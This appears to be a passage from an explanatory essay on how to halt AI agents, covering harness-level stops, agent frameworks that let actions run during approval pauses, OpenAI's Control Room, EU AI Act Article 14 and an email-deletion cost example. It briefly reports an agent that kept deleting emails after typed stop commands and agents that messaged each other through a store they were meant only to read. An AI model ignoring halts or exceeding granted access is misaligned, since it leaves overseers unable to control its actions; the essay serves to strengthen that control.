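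The rule could disappear because it existed only as text for the model to follow. If the harness had held every deletion until Yue pressed a button, a poor summary could not have removed that requirement. The failed stop commands were also only messages in the conversation, so the agent would stop only if the model received them, understood that they applied to the current work and stopped proposing deletions. The public accounts do not establish which of these steps failed. Killing the processes worked because it did not depend on the model.

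Developers can test whether a model obeys a typed instruction to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) inserts a halt after an agent's first or second command and counts the agent as stopped only if it issues no further commands. This standard is suitably strict, because an agent that acknowledges the halt and then makes another deletion has not stopped. But a model that passes this test a hundred times may still fail in a longer conversation, as OpenClaw did when it moved from the test inbox to the real one.

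### When an enforced stop does not hold

Stopping an agent through its harness is more reliable, but the harness can also have faults. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used software frameworks for building agents. In all six, an action could still take effect after the program had reported that the run was cancelled. This typically happened when a tool ran on a separate thread that the cancellation did not reach.

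Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before an action, but all five let other actions through during the pause. Suppose an agent proposes a refund and an email telling the customer about it at the same time, and only the refund needs approval. The framework holds the refund but sends the email. If the user then rejects the refund, the customer has already read that the money is on its way.

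In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, LangGraph, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 694 actions scheduled for later did. A faster human decision would not have helped, because the actions had finished before the framework could accept an answer.

Khan then connected four language models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks chosen to provoke the problem. An action ran despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate ranged from 44% for GPT-4o to zero for a DeepSeek model, because some models propose several actions at once and others work one step at a time. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models usually made changes one at a time, so the problem is probably much rarer in ordinary use. The models tested were also not the latest. But a framework that is safe only because its model works one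 step at a time could become unsafe when a developer changes the model.

Khan's remedy is a separate gate that holds every action until the person decides whether it can affect anything outside the agent. No action escaped the gate in any of the 1,200 runs, and the gate added about a millisecond to each change. It covers only actions that go through it, so a developer who forgets to connect a tool leaves that tool's actions unchecked.

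Joshi found a related fault in a harness Joshi had designed. When the user pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command. In all three trials, the command ran to completion and made its change anyway. A false report like this may be worse than a slow stop, because a user who reads "aborted" has no reason to look for another way to kill the command.

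### Halting many agents from one place

An AI developer may need to stop thousands of model runs at once. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a system for this, which tracks the company's research workloads and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room itself goes down, model output also stops.

That last feature prevents failed interventions at the risk of accidental disengagements. A fault in Control Room could interrupt a lot of research, but it could not leave models running with no way to stop them. This tradeoff is reasonable for research, where a halted training run can usually resume, but it would be harder to justify for an agent managing a hospital's medicine stocks.

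The 35 seconds begin with the decision to intervene, so they do not include the time it takes to notice a problem. Stopping a model's output is also different from stopping its actions. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that if the model's servers stop responding, the program around the model keeps running, as do any tool calls the model has already issued. Changes that were already completed also remain in place.

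### Five hundred emails

An invented example shows how these delays add up. An agent starts deleting the wrong 500 emails at five a second, so it will finish in 100 seconds. The user notices after 10 seconds. The number of emails deleted is:

emails deleted = 5 × (seconds to notice + seconds for the stop to take effect)

The last column of the table applies the same timing to an agent that sends 500 emails instead. It assumes that the mail service holds each one for 30 seconds before sending it, and that stopping the agent cancels those still waiting:

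emails sent = 5 × (stopping time − 30), or zero if the agent stops within 30 seconds

| How the user stops the agent | Agent stops after | Emails deleted | Emails sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press that works within a second | 11 s | 55 | 0 |
| Key press, but each action covers 100 emails | 20 s | 100 | 0 |
| Halt that takes 35 seconds | 45 s | 225 | 75 |
| One-minute run to another computer | 70 s | 350 | 200 |
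| Typed request that has no effect | Never | 500 | 500 |

The size of each action matters as much as how fast the stop key works. If the harness can stop the agent only between actions, and one action deletes 100 emails, a user who presses the key partway through still loses all 100. Smaller batches would let the user stop the agent with fewer emails lost, but would slow the agent down.

Being able to undo an action can matter more than either. Gmail keeps deleted messages in its bin for 30 days, so if the agent only moved emails there, the user could restore all 500 even without stopping it. If the agent emptied the bin as its last step, stopping it any time before the 100-second mark would save every email. A designer should therefore put the approval prompt just before the agent empties the bin, so that the user answers one prompt about a permanent loss instead of 500 about deletions they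 could reverse.

A hold on outgoing mail works the same way, but only if stopping the agent also stops the emails already in the queue. If the harness stops the agent but leaves 150 emails waiting in the mail service, they will all go out half a minute later.

In the same example, suppose the agent asks once before permanently deleting the emails, and the user refuses 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did. The average loss is 0.864 × 500 = 432 emails. With a fast stop key and no prompt, the user loses 55 emails if someone is watching and 500 if nobody is. The stop key therefore has the lower average loss if someone is watching more than about 15% of the time. For an agent that works overnight, the prompt is better, because the agent will wait until morning for an answer.

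### What should happen after a stop?

Restarting an agent is harder than releasing a steering wheel, because the agent may have left work half done. Clearing a stop should not itself restart anything, as with a factory emergency stop. Joshi warns of a harness that restarts after a crash and resumes work the user had deliberately stopped.

#### Unfinished actions and changed files

The model needs an accurate record of what happened to each action. If a payment goes through but the record shows that it failed, the model may pay again. Khan found this kind of error in both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph. When an agent resumed after an approval, they reran the whole step and repeated an action. Three other frameworks avoided this by saving completed work.

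The harness can report each action to the model as finished, never started, or of unknown outcome. Joshi's wording for an unknown outcome instructs the model to check before repeating the action. An agent stopped partway through a bank transfer would then check the account before sending more money.

When a user stops an agent partway through a task, the files stay as the agent left them, which may be worse than either the original or the finished version. If an agent stops after renaming a function in 12 of 30 files, the program may no longer run. The user should be able to see which files changed and choose between restoring them and letting the agent finish. Restoring them automatically could erase edits the user has made to the same files in the meantime.

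#### Subordinate agents

An agent can start other agents to handle parts of its task. Joshi's rule is that stopping the main agent must also stop its helpers and record who stopped them. A command a helper already started can keep running after the helper stops, so the harness also has to track the processes each helper launched.

Agents without a common parent are harder to stop. *The Law of Stop* describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 in which a group of agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. Stopping one agent in such a group would not remove the messages it had left for the others, so the people responsible may also have to cut off the shared channel.

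#### Earlier permissions

Stopping an agent should also withdraw any approval prompt still on the screen. Otherwise the user could later click an old "Allow" button and set off the action they had meant to prevent.

It is less clear whether an override should cancel permissions the user gave earlier. Someone who presses Escape to add a detail probably still wants the agent to run tests without asking, but someone who presses it because emails are disappearing probably doesn't want the agent to keep its permission to delete them. The rule for bringing a system back after an override can help here. If an unwanted deletion is 50 times as harmful as one extra prompt (an invented ratio), the agent should keep the permission only when there is at least a 98% chance that the user still wants it to. That is very unlikely if the user stopped the agent in the middle of a deletion.

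A harness could therefore cancel only the permission that allowed the interrupted action. Cancelling every permission after every stop would be simpler, but users would face a new round of prompts each time and might hesitate to press the key, as some drivers in the Stanford experiment hesitated to switch off the automation.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

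These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the lawmakers moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. An agent that tidies someone's private inbox is not high-risk under these rules, so Article 14 would not have covered the OpenClaw incident.

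The article doesn't limit how long a stop may take or how many steps it may involve, but its reference to a safe state excludes some of the failures above. A recruitment agent that stopped producing text but kept sending rejection letters would not really have halted. Sometimes the safest course is to finish the current action, for example when an agent is halfway through updating a database and stopping immediately would corrupt it.

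Other proposals are more specific about what should stop. The AI Kill Switch Act, which *The Law of Stop* discusses, lists four measures: stopping the model from running, ending access to it, suspending a particular pattern of use, and shutting the system down. An authority could suspend one dangerous use without switching off a service that many people depend on.

### Which findings from vehicles apply?

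The research on steering resistance does not apply directly to software agents. A driver with a hand on the wheel can feel the automation begin to turn and can oppose it a little or a lot. A person supervising a software agent learns what it is doing from text on a screen, often after it has acted, and they can't use a stop key to show how strongly they disagree. Designers have to provide gradual control in other ways, such as letting the user edit a plan or correct one step while the agent continues with the rest.

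Accidental inputs are also easier to tell from deliberate ones in software than on a steering wheel. Few people press Escape or a labelled stop button by accident, and most can easily restart the agent. The strongest reason for a high override threshold in a car is that an accidental disengagement may leave nobody steering. An agent working on files rarely poses a similar risk, but some agents do, such as one partway through moving a company's website to a new server.

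Another difference is that a software agent can often delay the harmful part of an action until a person has had time to object, which a car cannot do in the middle of a swerve. Designers can have the agent hold most emails for 30 seconds before sending them and keep most deleted files in a bin for a month.

Unlike a driver, who supervises one car, a person may run many software agents at once. If ten agents each ask for approval 20 times an hour, the person gets a prompt every 18 seconds and has little time to read any of them. The person also needs one control that stops a single agent and another that stops all of them. If the only control stops every agent, a user with one misbehaving agent and nine useful ones has a reason to delay using it.

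The aircraft accidents apply more directly. When an agent's model has stopped but its commands are still running, the user faces the same problem as the pilots of Aeroflot 593, whose autopilot had only partly disconnected. The screen should list what is still running and show "stopped" only once the harness has confirmed that nothing is.
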